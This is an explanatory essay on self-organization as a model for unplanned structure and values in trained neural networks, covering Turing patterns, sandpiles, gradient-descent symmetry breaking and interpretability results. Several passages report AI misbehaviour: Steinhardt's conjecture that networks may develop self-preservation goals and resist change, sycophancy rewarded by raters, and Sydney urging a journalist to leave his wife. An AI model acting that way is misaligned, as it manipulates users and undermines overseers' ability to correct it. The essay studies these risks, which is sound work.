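# Self-organization as a model of unplanned capabilities and values in trained neural networks

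## What self-organization means and how neural networks are trained

A system self-organizes when its parts interact using local information and form an overall pattern that no outside control imposes. Scientists use the idea to explain bird flocks, zebra stripes, ripples in sand dunes and termite nests. Some researchers now apply it to artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind modern language models, because training gives these networks internal structure, abilities and even value-like dispositions that no programmer wrote in.

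### The definition

Biologists usually use the definition of self-organization in *Self-Organization in Biological Systems* (Camazine and colleagues, 2001). The global pattern must arise "solely from numerous interactions among the lower-level components of the system", and those components must follow rules that use only local information, without reference to the pattern as a whole.

A school of fish is a familiar example of self-organization. The school turns as one body, though no fish leads it or has a plan for it. *Self-Organization in Relation to Several Similar Concepts* (Anderson, 2002) explains that the school forms because each fish reacts to the movements of its immediate neighbours. These reactions are local interactions, which are influences that depend only on the states of a component and its neighbours. In 1987 the programmer Craig Reynolds simulated lifelike flocks of birds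 using just three rules of this kind. *Self-Organizing Systems* (Gershenson, 2024) lists the rules: each bird avoids crashing, turns toward the average heading of its neighbours, and moves toward their average position.

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early cyberneticist, introduced the modern term in 1947 to describe a machine that runs deterministically and still changes its own organization. According to *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019), the word had appeared earlier, mostly in nineteenth-century writing about societies. Ashby later took a stricter view, arguing in *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962) that no machine organizes itself.

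Self-organization requires more than local rules. Camazine's *(Self-) Organized Activity*, an early account of the work behind the book, also rules out well-informed leaders, blueprints, recipes and templates. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues (1997) describe how termites use a template to build a chamber around their queen. The queen gives off a pheromone that thins out with distance, and workers drop soil where its concentration falls within a certain range. If the queen is moved, they build new walls around her new position, at a roughly constant distance from her body. They do not build around a wax dummy of the queen. Each worker uses only what it can smell where it stands, so the information is local, but the shape of the wall comes from the queen rather than from interactions among the workers. Bonabeau and colleagues therefore distinguish this from self-organization. To call a neural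 network self-organizing, one has to show that its training data do not act as a template in this way.

Collier and Taylor (2003), in *Self-Organization in Sensor Networks*, object that the biologists' definition relies on words like "pattern" and "local", which are no easier to define than self-organization. They prefer to ask whether a collection of units coordinates to achieve a goal more efficiently. That test suits the sensor networks they were building, but it's a weak one for trained neural networks, which would probably pass almost automatically because training makes a network better at a goal.

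### Three criteria

The stricter definition and what people usually expect of self-organized systems give three things to check in a trained network, though the three do not carry equal weight.

**The core idea of self-organization is that the system has no central controller.** In *When Is Self-Organization Used in Biological Systems?*, Seeley (2002) treats self-organization and decentralized control as the same thing. Following the economists Friedrich von Hayek and Herbert Simon, he describes centralized control as requiring a central body that receives information from all over the system, combines it into a decision, and sends instructions back out. An ant colony has no such body; the queen lays eggs and gives no orders. If training a network involves all of these steps, "self-organization" is the wrong word for it. Whether there is a controller also matters in practice, because a controller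 gives people a place to intervene.

**Robustness.** Seeley notes that decentralized systems tend to survive the loss of parts, while a centralized one can fail completely when it loses its manager. Robustness is typical of self-organized systems but isn't part of the definition. Anderson collected ten published definitions of self-organization, and none mentions it. A fragile system can be self-organized, and an engineer can make a centrally controlled one robust by adding spares. A system that survives the loss of parts can also work badly. Seeley cites army ants in Guyana that followed one another around a circle of about 100 metres for two days, dying of exhaustion, with no ant able to stop the march. Robustness is included as a criterion because much of the worry about AI depends on it. If trained networks are as robust as ant colonies, unwanted traits may be hard to remove.

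"Without external control" has no meaning until an analyst draws a boundary between the system that supposedly organizes itself and its environment. If the boundary encloses only a network's weights, the training procedure, the data and the human raters are all external influences. A wider boundary makes some of these influences internal. The physicist Hermann Haken, whose definition is among Anderson's ten, allowed outside influence so long as it was not specific, meaning that "the structure or functioning is not impressed on the system". Heat under a pan of oil is unspecific in this sense because it makes the oil circulate without specifying where the currents go. It is much less clear whether a billion pages of human text are unspecific.

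Whether a system counts as self-organizing also depends on what the analyst measures. In *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, Gershenson and Heylighen imagine motionless agents scattered across a space, which then gather into a swarm. The agents' positions become more ordered, but their velocities become less ordered, since all of them started at zero. The swarm is therefore self-organizing by one measure and self-disorganizing by the other. Gershenson and Heylighen conclude that self-organization is a way of modelling systems rather than a class of systems. That may be right, but the label then means little unless its user commits to a boundary and a measure before looking at the result.

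### How training works

A neural network is a long calculation built from many small, similar steps. Its units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes on a simple function of the sum. Large language models have billions of weights or more. Developers choose the size and layout of the network, but they do not set the weights one by one. Before training, the weights are random and the output is noise.

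Training a neural network consists of reducing its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "mat" and the model had given it a probability of 0.1, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. With a probability of 0.5, the loss would be about 0.7.

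Gradient descent lowers the loss through repeated small changes to every weight. For each weight *w* it uses the slope ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the loss *L* would rise if *w* rose a little:

new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. The step lowers each weight whose increase would raise the loss, raises each weight whose increase would lower it, and leaves the rest unchanged. Training repeats this step many thousands of times or more, each time on a new batch of examples.

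Backpropagation computes the slopes for all the weights in one backward pass. Nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network would also work, but a model with a billion weights would need a billion reruns for a single training step. Backpropagation instead starts from the error at the output and passes error signals back through the layers until every weight has its own slope. Each weight therefore changes in response to a number that depends on the loss of the whole network, which makes it hard to claim that training uses only local information.

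Some parts of a training run are random, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, and a number called the seed determines them. Two runs with different seeds can reach nearly the same loss with quite different weights.

Modern language models are trained in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as helpful answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model can learn without an example answer to copy. It produces a reply or carries out a task, a person, another model or an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The loss, target data, human ratings and rewards all indicate which outputs to favour, and together they make up the training signal.

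### What "unplanned" can mean

People can mean quite different things when they call a capability unplanned, or "emergent". Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, found two main uses in writing about language models. Some researchers mean a surprising jump in test scores as models get bigger, and others mean any ability that nobody explicitly trained the model to have. An ability can be emergent in either sense whether or not the training signal favoured it, so it helps to keep three questions separate.

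- Was it *specified*? That is, did the developers set it as a target?
- Was it *predicted*? Did anyone expect it, at that size of model or at that point in training?
- Was it *rewarded*? Did the training signal favour it, on purpose or not?

Training can reward a capability that nobody specified as a target, such as grammar. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts how researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict missing words and found that it had recovered much of the hidden structure of sentences without explicit instruction. Knowing a sentence's grammar helps a great deal in guessing its missing word, so the loss rewarded learning it. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, looks similar. No developer asks for it, but human raters who enjoy agreement may well reward it. Other outcomes aren't rewarded at all. If two neurons are interchangeable,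 the loss is the same whichever one ends up detecting a feature, so the random seed determines which one does.

Krakauer and colleagues give a physical example of a property that is unplanned in every sense. A quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed, and this property was "never a target of design, learning, or selection". Very few properties of a language model are like that. It is safest to call a property "unplanned" when the developers did not specify it as a target, whether or not the training signal favoured it.

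### The proposal

Several recent works discuss self-organization in trained networks. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) applies the term to patterns of correlation among neurons that form during training. *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats language models as complex adaptive systems. It cites Haken's idea of a system that finds its organization "without direct external guidance", then describes weights that adjust to training text, with little attention to whether that text counts as guidance. Others are more careful. Krakauer and colleagues point out that learning adjusts every component of a network individually, so there is no obvious "free" structure like the one atoms produce when they form a crystal. Gershenson, who generally favors the concept, thinks it remains to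 be seen whether calling language models self-organizing is useful.

In 2023, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, set out the version that matters most for AI safety. He credits Dan Hendrycks, a former student, as an early proponent of this view. Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* devotes a chapter to complex systems.

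Steinhardt claims that deep networks are complex adaptive systems, meaning systems of many interacting components that adapt to their environment and change together over time. In a network, the components are the weights or layers. In other such systems they are drivers, firms, species or voters, and attempts to control those systems have a poor record. For example, a city may widen its highways to relieve congestion, only for the new road space to attract more drivers and make traffic worse than before. Steinhardt attributes such failures to feedback among the parts and to emergence, which means that large-scale behaviour does not reduce easily to small-scale behaviour. Where order has formed without central control, as in human culture, there is no obvious point at which to redirect it. The parts also tend to duplicate one another's work, so changing one may achieve little, just as closing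 one street sends the cars down the next.

That inference is strongest for culture, which nobody has direct means of controlling. The developers of a network have several, including the data, the loss and the option of further training, though duplication gives some reason to doubt that these can change the particular structure a developer wants to change. The argument is also weaker if "complex" partly means "hard to understand", because it is then unsurprising that complex systems are hard to control. And most of the examples are one-off interventions, while a developer can train, test and retrain.

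The more worrying part of the argument is about goals. Ant colonies find food and defend themselves even though each ant follows simple rules, and organizations routinely pursue goals other than their stated mission. Steinhardt thinks such goals are hard to predict from a system's components, and that two of them, self-preservation and growth, recur often. The closest counterpart in a language model is a value, here meaning a stable tendency to prefer some outcomes or actions across many situations. This definition doesn't imply that the model experiences anything.

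An obvious objection is that drivers, ants and firms are adaptive agents, while neurons are not. Steinhardt accepts this difference but calls it only partial, for two reasons. First, groups of neurons might come to act as agents even if single neurons never do. Steinhardt compares this to obsessive-compulsive disorder, where a compulsion that must live in some network of brain cells produces rationalizations for itself and can resist attempts to get rid of it. Second, a deployed model interacts with users, other AI systems and the internet, and many of those are agents. The first reason is a conjecture about what training might produce. The second is plainly true, but the agents it adds are outside the model, so the system that adapts is now the model plus the society around it.

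Steinhardt pointed to evidence from neural networks themselves, including duplicated functions inside models and the behavior of Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which insisted to one user that the year was 2022 and tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. Steinhardt thought that resistance to change and emergent goals, the two hardest problems on the list, were not yet common in deep networks in 2023. He expected them to arrive and wanted work on them to start before they did.

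## How local interactions produce order

Whether Steinhardt's comparison is good depends on how order forms. Textbook cases follow roughly the same steps. A system starts nearly uniform, with small random differences between its parts. Positive feedback, in which a change leads to more change in the same direction, makes some of those differences grow. Competition or inhibition then limits the growth, and the system settles into a stable pattern. Anderson lists the ingredients as positive feedback, negative feedback, randomness and many interactions.

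### Turing's chemical patterns

In *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis*, Alan Turing (1952) worked out the classic physical case, starting from a puzzle about embryos. An early embryo is almost a perfect sphere. Chemical reactions and diffusion have no preferred direction, so a perfectly spherical embryo should stay spherical and could never develop into an animal such as a horse. Turing answered that no embryo is perfectly spherical. Each has tiny irregularities, which differ from one embryo to the next and grow once the uniform state becomes unstable.

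Turing's smallest example has two cells and two chemicals, X and Y. X promotes the production of both chemicals and Y suppresses both, so biologists now call X an activator and Y an inhibitor. Within each cell, reactions change the concentrations at these rates:

rate of X = 5X − 6Y + 1

rate of Y = 6X − 7Y + 1

Both rates are zero when X = 1 and Y = 1, so two identical cells with those concentrations stay as they are. Each chemical also leaks from the cell that has more of it to the cell that has less. For each unit of difference in concentration, X flows at a rate of 0.5 and Y at 4.5, so the inhibitor spreads nine times as easily as the activator.

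Now suppose that chance leaves the first cell with slightly more of both (X = 1.06, Y = 1.02) and the second with slightly less (X = 0.94, Y = 0.98). In the first cell, this happens:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Change from reactions | +0.18 | +0.22 |
| Change from leakage | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Net change | +0.12 | +0.04 |

The second cell loses as much as the first gains. The cell that had more gets more still, and the gap grows exponentially. A tiny random difference has made two interchangeable cells different, which is called symmetry breaking.

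Diffusion, surprisingly, helps maintain the difference between the cells here, though it normally evens out concentrations. If the first cell were isolated, its extra X would produce extra Y, which would suppress X until both returned to 1. When the cells exchange chemicals, much of the Y moves into the neighboring cell and suppresses X there instead. In a larger tissue, each peak of X suppresses other peaks nearby, so the peaks end up at a regular spacing that depends on the reaction and diffusion rates.

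Turing also computed patterns on a ring of twenty cells, for which the theory gave 3.33 peaks, so three was the most likely number. Two "specimens" had the same chemistry but different random disturbances. Their final patterns were almost indistinguishable once the cells were renumbered, so the random disturbances had determined little besides the positions of the peaks. The disturbances had more influence when the instability built up quickly, and could then occasionally produce four peaks. Turing thought four peaks were not a serious possibility when it built up slowly.

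Disturbances have a lasting effect when they arrive around the time the uniform state loses its stability. Those that arrive well before then die out, and those that arrive long afterwards have less time to grow. A small but consistent bias around that time can also determine the outcome instead of chance. Turing used this to explain why nearly all members of some species have the same handedness. An asymmetry in the molecules only needs to be larger than the random noise.

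Molecules keep reacting and diffusing after the pattern has formed, and it lasts only while "fuel" chemicals supply energy. Because the tissue receives this energy, it isn't an isolated system, so the pattern doesn't violate the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated system never falls. Turing invented the reactions to keep the arithmetic easy, and called the model "a simplification and an idealization, and consequently a falsification". It establishes that local chemistry can produce a pattern, but not which real patterns form this way.

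Anderson suggests, as a guess to test, that parts self-organize only when their influence on one another is neither too strong nor too weak. If rigid rods joined every fish in a school to its neighbours, one fish's turn would fix everyone else's and the school would be a solid object, while if the fish had no influence on one another, there would be no school. Mixing also matters. The Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, which takes place in a chemical mixture, forms spirals and circles in a still dish, but when the mixture is stirred, the whole liquid alternates between red and blue. Backpropagation is arguably closer to stirring than to a still dish, because it ties every weight to one overall loss.

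### The simplest equation

One equation captures most of this. Let *x* stand for the strength of the pattern. Zero means that the two cells are the same, a positive number means that the first has more, and a negative number means that the second has more. Then

dx/dt = rx − x³

where dx/dt is the rate at which *x* changes. The term *rx* is the feedback, which makes a small *x* grow whenever *r* is positive. The term −*x*³ is the limit, which hardly matters while *x* is small and wins when *x* is large. Turing arrived at an equation of this form for the height of a chemical wave.

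If *r* is below zero, both terms push *x* back to 0 and the system stays uniform. If *r* is 0.25, *x* can remain constant at 0, +0.5 or −0.5, but the uniform state at 0 is unstable, so small deviations from it grow. If *x* starts at +0.001, the feedback term is 0.00025 and the limiting term is only a billionth, so *x* grows until it reaches +0.5, where both terms equal 0.125. A start at −0.001 leads to −0.5 in the same way, so an initial difference of 0.002 grows to a difference of 1.

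The growth doesn't look steady from outside:

| Time | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

An observer who can't detect anything below 0.1 would see nothing for the first 18 units of time and then a rapid rise, although *r* never changed. A sudden appearance during training is therefore poor evidence that the system has just crossed a threshold.

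The equation has a real threshold at *r* = 0. Above it, the pattern settles at a strength of √r, which is 0.1 when *r* is 0.01 and 0.5 when *r* is 0.25. Order therefore grows continuously from zero, which makes *r* = 0 a critical point, the setting at which a system passes continuously from one kind of collective behaviour to another. Near this point, the settled pattern recovers slowly from small disturbances. They fade at a rate of 2*r*, so halving *r* doubles the recovery time. If the cubic term has the opposite sign, it adds to the growth instead of limiting it, and order appears in a jump and keeps growing until some further effect stops it, which Turing called "catastrophic instability".

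The values +0.5 and −0.5 are attractors, meaning states that the system moves toward from many starting points. They make the pattern robust to disturbances of limited size. If a disturbance lowers *x* from 0.5 to 0.1, *x* climbs back to 0.5, but if it lowers *x* to −0.1, *x* moves to −0.5 and stays there.

The same equation describes gradient descent in very small steps. Its right-hand side is minus the slope of the curve L = x⁴/4 − rx²/2, so following the equation moves *x* downhill toward a minimum. When *r* is 0.25, the curve has two equally deep minima, at ±0.5. Symmetry breaking in a trained network therefore isn't enough to show that training is self-organization rather than loss minimization, since training could be both.

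### Order parameters

Hermann Haken built a field called synergetics around the claim that, near a threshold, one number can often describe the order in a system with many parts, such as the cells in a tissue or the atoms in a laser. Haken (2017), in *What Can Synergetics Contribute to Embodied Aesthetics?*, uses the example of a swimming pool. A few swimmers each go their own way. Above a certain density, they get in one another's way so much that they start swimming in circles, and anyone who enters the pool has to join in. The density is the control parameter, which corresponds to *r*. The strength of the circular motion is the order parameter, which corresponds to *x*. An order parameter is one or a few numbers that summarize how ordered the whole system is.

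Haken developed these ideas from the laser. According to *Self-organisation of complex dynamical systems*, a laser contains more than 10¹⁸ active atoms between two mirrors. An outside source pumps energy into the atoms but doesn't set the direction in which they emit light, and at first they emit it in random directions. Past a threshold, the light bouncing between the mirrors stimulates more and more atoms to emit matching light, which builds into one coherent wave.

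One number is enough to describe the system near the threshold because the emerging pattern changes slowly, while everything else quickly settles into a state determined by the pattern. Turing had used the same simplification, setting the fast-fading waves to their equilibrium values and keeping one equation for the wave that grew.

Haken makes the stronger claim that the order parameter also "prescribes the action of the individual parts", while the parts jointly create the order parameter. He calls this loop circular causality. The claim is odd if taken literally, since a swimmer responds to the people nearby and not to a number that describes the pool. *How causal is "circular causality"?* examines whether circular causality exists in the world or is only a helpful way to explain it. Gershenson and Heylighen take the second view. They argue that the two levels are two descriptions of the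 same thing, so they correlate without one causing the other. On that view, finding a number that summarizes a network is very different from finding a part that controls it.

Haken's framework may not apply widely. In the online notebook *Self-Organization* (1997), the statistician Cosma Shalizi credits Haken with encouraging early work but complains that his books have "no real applicability beyond the few examples he started with".

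### Sandpiles and self-organized criticality

The equation above gives critical behaviour only if someone sets *r* close to zero. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987), in *Self-Organized Criticality*, proposed that some systems reach a critical point without such tuning. They illustrate this with a pile of sand, which their 1988 paper, *Self-organized criticality*, explains more fully. As grains are added one at a time, the pile steepens until it reaches a critical slope, after which extra sand slides off. A pile that starts too steep collapses to the same slope, so the critical state is an attractor.

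The computer model is a grid in which each square has a number for the local steepness of the pile. The rule for changing these numbers involves only a square and its four neighbours. When a square's number exceeds a limit, it falls by 4 and each neighbour's number rises by 1, which may push the neighbours over the limit too.

In a one-dimensional pile, every square ends up exactly at its limit. If every square on a grid were at its limit, one toppling square would set off all four neighbours, they would set off theirs, and the slide would spread across the whole grid. Such slides leave behind squares well below the limit. The pile comes to rest when there are just enough of these squares to stop a disturbance from spreading indefinitely.

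In that state a small push can move one square or most of the grid. When Bak and colleagues disturbed single sites on 50-by-50 grids, the number of slides of size *s* fell off roughly as s^(−0.98), so a slide ten times as large was about ten times as rare. This relationship is a power law, which means slides have no typical size. They distinguished such systems from Haken's because a few collective variables can't describe a state in which all the parts hold one another in balance.

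They hoped that the idea would explain fractals and a common kind of noise in rivers, resistors and starlight, but it has proved less universal. In experiments, the behavior of real rice piles depended much more on the details than the theory had predicted. The model also needs sand to arrive very slowly, so that each avalanche ends before the next begins, which is arguably a form of tuning. Plenty of self-organized systems aren't critical at all. Turing's finished pattern, for example, has a definite spacing between its peaks, while a critical state has no such characteristic length.

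### What counts as more ordered

All of these examples look more ordered at the end than at the start. As with the swarm of agents, though, that depends on the description. The usual measure of disorder is entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where *p* is the probability of each state and the sum runs over all of them. Entropy, in bits, is highest when every state is equally likely. Gershenson and Heylighen imagine a system with four states, a1, a2, b1 and b2. At first their probabilities are 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4. Later they are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3.

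| Description | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate states | 1.72 | 1.97 |
| Two groups: a1 with a2, b1 with b2 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Two groups: a1 with b1, a2 with b2 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The system and the change are the same in every row, but the system appears to organize itself slightly when its states are grouped by letter and to become disordered when they are grouped by number. With enough freedom to choose the grouping, almost any system counts as self-organizing. Gershenson repeats an example from the cyberneticist Stafford Beer, in which ice cream straight from the freezer gains entropy as it softens, yet becomes better organized if its function is to be pleasant to eat.

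*Quantifying Self-Organization with Optimal Predictors* (Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger, 2004) argues that entropy is the wrong measure of organization. Some very cold physical systems have extremely low entropy and no visible organization, while living things are plainly organized and never have low entropy. The paper instead measures how much information about a system's past is needed to predict its future as well as possible. A series of fair coin flips scores zero because knowing the past doesn't help. An endless row of zeros also scores zero because the next digit is always the same. An alternating series, 010101…, scores one bit because predicting the next digit requires knowing the last one.

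To apply this to a grid, they list the past states that could have affected each point. They then group the pasts that give the same probabilities for what comes next, and calculate how much information it takes to say which group applies. A system has organized if that number rises, and it has *self*-organized if at least part of the rise doesn't come from outside.

One test of the measure used a 300-by-300 grid of cells in four colours, where a cell moves to the next colour once a set number of its neighbours have that colour. Starting from random colours, the grid produces rotating spirals, turbulence, static blocks or small local oscillations, depending on that number. In all 30 runs of each kind, the measure rose and then levelled off. It ended highest for the spirals, followed by the turbulence, the blocks and the oscillations. This order matches how organized the patterns look, though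 the last two are hard to rank by eye.

The grid gets no input, however, so all of its organization must come from inside. Shalizi and colleagues had no method for determining how much of a rise in organization comes from a system's own dynamics and how much from structured outside input. Shalizi's notebook, *Self-Organization*, calls this the problem of "exorcising demons" and gives learning as an example. The gap is serious here because a language model's input is extremely structured. One test Shalizi and colleagues suggested in 2004 is to replace the input with statistically similar noise and see how much the rise changes.

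### What self-organization predicts about a trained network

If training is self-organization in the sense of these models, trained networks should have six features, though several of these would probably appear even if it is not.

1. Structure that nobody specified. Nobody wrote Turing's peaks into the starting concentrations, and a network should likewise contain organization that its developers never wrote in. Ordinary optimization predicts this just as well, and so does natural selection, which produced eyes without a drawing. This is the weakest evidence of the six.

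2. Thresholds. As the amount of data, the size of the model or some other quantity changes smoothly, certain kinds of order should appear at a particular value. But a test with no partial credit can also turn steady improvement into a jump, and slow exponential growth can look sudden with no threshold at all. A change in the network's internal structure, with slow recovery from disturbances near the threshold, would be better evidence than a jump in scores.

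3. Outcomes that vary with the seed among equivalent patterns. Two runs should differ in which neuron does a job and largely agree on the jobs, much as Turing's two specimens matched after renumbering. Gradient descent on any loss with the same symmetry predicts this too. If every seed gave the same result neuron by neuron, that would count against symmetry breaking by chance and suggest a consistent bias or a template.

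4. Critical signatures, such as power laws and responses of every size. Only self-organized *criticality* predicts these, so their absence wouldn't refute self-organization in general. Their presence wouldn't settle much either. Many processes produce power laws, and word frequencies in ordinary text already follow one, so tests for criticality in networks have to rule out the data as the source.

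5. Recovery from damage. If the organized state is an attractor, it should return after a small disturbance, though a large one may lead to a different pattern. Turing's example was *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal that can regrow whole from a severed piece. Spare parts also allow survival, so regrowth is the more telling sign. Regrowth requires the process that made the pattern to be still running, and for a network's weights that process normally stops when training does. If developers resume training and the lost function comes back, the loss may be what restored it.

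6. No single part that directs the rest. This is the core criterion, and a design with a manager in it predicts the opposite. Even so, a central process can make a decentralized product: a planning office can lay out a city in which nobody directs the traffic. A search that finds no controlling neuron in a finished network would still leave open whether something controlled its training.

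## How gradient descent produces structure inside a network

Two hidden neurons in the same layer are interchangeable, as Turing's two cells were. If they start with the same incoming and outgoing weights, gradient descent never makes them different.

Suppose a network has one input, two hidden neurons and one output, and each neuron simply passes on its weighted input. Both hidden neurons have an incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 0.2. If the input is 1, each contributes 0.1 to the output, for a total of 0.2. If the target is 1, the error is 0.8. If the loss is half the squared error, gradient descent raises each incoming weight in proportion to the error times the neuron's outgoing weight, and each outgoing weight in proportion to the error times the neuron's activity. At a learning rate of 0.1, both incoming weights rise to 0.516 and both outgoing weights to 0.24. The two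 neurons are still identical, so the next step will also change them by the same amounts.

Reordering the data doesn't separate two identical neurons, because both receive every example at the same moment. A layer of a thousand identical neurons can therefore do no more than one neuron with a larger outgoing weight. Random starting weights give each neuron slightly different slopes, which lets the neurons specialize. Other noise, such as switching off neurons at random during training, can also separate them.

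A small difference between neurons doesn't always grow. Whether it does depends on the loss, just as growth in Turing's tissue depended on the reaction and leakage rates. Two neurons move apart where two different neurons would lower the loss more than two copies would. Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can have the opposite effect. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, argue that weight decay merges neurons whose weights are already close. They conjecture that even a very wide layer then ends up with a limited number of distinct neurons, and they prove a special case.

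### Learning in a deep linear network

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived an exact solution for the whole course of learning in a deep linear network, a simple kind of network whose neurons pass on their weighted sums unchanged. A network with no hidden layer could produce the same outputs, but it would learn them differently.

The training data contain patterns, each linking a group of inputs to a group of outputs. In a data set about animals, one pattern might link the birds to wings and feathers. Its strength *s* measures how strongly the two groups go together (technically, *s* is a singular value of the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs). Let *a* be the weight that carries this pattern into the hidden layer and *b* the weight that carries it out again. The network then reproduces the pattern with strength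 *ab*, and the pattern's share of the loss is ½(s − ab)². Gradient descent in very small steps gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ, the inverse of the learning rate, sets the unit of time. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, which is positive feedback. Growth stops when *ab* equals *s*.

If both weights start small, they stay roughly equal. Setting *b* equal to *a* turns the first equation into

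τ da/dt = sa − a³

This is the equation for Turing's patterns, dx/dt = rx − x³, with *s* in place of *r*. Its two attractors are +√s and −√s. Both give the same product and therefore the same loss, so the sign of the starting weights determines which one the weights reach.

Saxe and colleagues followed the product *u* = *ab*, which is what affects the output. It obeys

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

and a pattern that starts at u₀ reaches half its final strength at time

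t = (τ/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

From a start of 0.001, a pattern with *s* = 3 takes 1.33τ to reach half strength, and one with *s* = 1 takes 3.45τ. If a network learns both at once, training looks like this:

| Time (in units of τ) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pattern (*s* = 3) | 0.001 | 0.36 | 2.95 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Weak pattern (*s* = 1) | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
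| Loss | 5.00 | 3.99 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The weak pattern seems to be missing until the strong one is finished, but it has been growing exponentially the whole time. Smaller starting weights make this delay longer. Starting from one millionth, the weak pattern would take 6.91τ to reach half strength, twice as long as before.

Without the hidden layer, each pattern has only one weight, and the equation becomes τ du/dt = s − u. Learning is then fastest at the beginning, with no plateau, and both patterns reach half their final strength at 0.69τ. The patterns' relative strengths come from the data, but the interaction between the two layers makes the network learn the stronger pattern first and makes each rise abrupt.

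The solution assumes uncorrelated inputs and starting weights arranged so that the patterns don't interfere. From ordinary random weights, the patterns compete for the same hidden neurons at first, which delays learning somewhat. Saxe and colleagues tested the solution on 32 items with 1,000 properties each, generated from a branching tree so that items on nearby branches had similar properties. The predicted curves were close to those of a linear network that started from small random weights. They were also close to those of a network with nonlinear neurons, though Saxe and colleagues thought this second match probably depended on the task.

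The feedback and the limit from Turing's model carry over to training, at least in this simple case, but the final pattern has a different source. A deep linear network stops growing a pattern when the pattern's strength matches the value of *s* in the data, whereas nothing outside Turing's tissue contained the spacing of the peaks. In that respect, the network is closer to termites building a wall around their queen. The interaction is also only partly local, because each weight's growth depends in part on the remaining error at the network's output.

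The data don't determine the individual weights, however. If *s* is 3, the network can finish with both weights at 1.73, or with one at 3 and the other at 1, and its outputs will be identical. The starting weights determine which pair it reaches, because a² − b² stays constant during training, though exactly so only if the steps are infinitely small. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) argues that the larger, noisier steps of real training can erase some of the starting weights' influence.

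### Plateaus and symmetry

When a deep linear network has learned its strong pattern and barely started on the weak one, the loss is nearly flat in every direction, though it can still fall a long way. The network is near what mathematicians call a saddle point. Training is slow there and speeds up as the network moves away. Several researchers think nonlinear networks with small starting weights also learn by moving from one saddle point to the next.

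Ziyin and colleagues propose that symmetries produce most of these saddles. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their weights, never changes a network's output. If the neurons are identical, the swap also leaves the weights unchanged, and the layer behaves like one with fewer neurons. On this view, each rapid fall in the loss happens when some identical neurons become different, which gives the network more distinct parts.

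To test this, Ziyin and colleagues trained a small network to imitate another network, starting from weights so small that its neurons were nearly identical. They recorded when the distance between each pair of neurons passed a threshold. These moments coincided well with the periods of rapid learning, and the loss stayed flat in between. The match supports the proposal but doesn't establish which change caused the other, since rapid learning moves weights apart anyway. Ziyin and colleagues say only that symmetry breaking is "potentially" the cause of the rapid learning.

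*Exploring the Energy Landscape of RBMs* (2025) studies the restricted Boltzmann machine, an older kind of network that learns the probability distribution of its data. The paper found that training breaks a rotational symmetry in the weights, and linked this to the network learning different features in stages. But symmetry is a poor guide to how well a network will perform. In *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations*, Ashworth, Liò and Caso (2025) built different amounts of symmetry into small networks that were learning a transformation from physics. Networks with too many symmetry constraints did badly on new cases, and so did overly complex ones.

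### Circuits for modular addition

The patterns a deep linear network learns are already present in the data as correlations. A more interesting test is whether training produces a method of calculation that nobody supplied. The best-studied example comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with the right answers but no hint about how to calculate them.

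The trained network turned out to use trigonometry. It places each number on a circle, as on a clock face, and combines the positions of *a* and *b* to get the position of *a* + *b*. It then gives each possible answer *c* a score based on

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which is highest, at 1, when *c* is the right answer. The whole number *k* is the frequency, meaning how many places apart on the circle consecutive numbers sit.

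With only one frequency *k*, whatever its value, some wrong answer scores 0.998, barely less than the right answer's 1. The network therefore adds the scores from several frequencies, because different wrong answers score high at each one. The main network in the experiment used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the answer one higher scores about −2.

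Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network's calculations. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise. Such checks matter because several standard methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random, untrained weights, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The modular addition account is unusually well supported because its explicit formula for the network's scores accounts for 95% of their variation.

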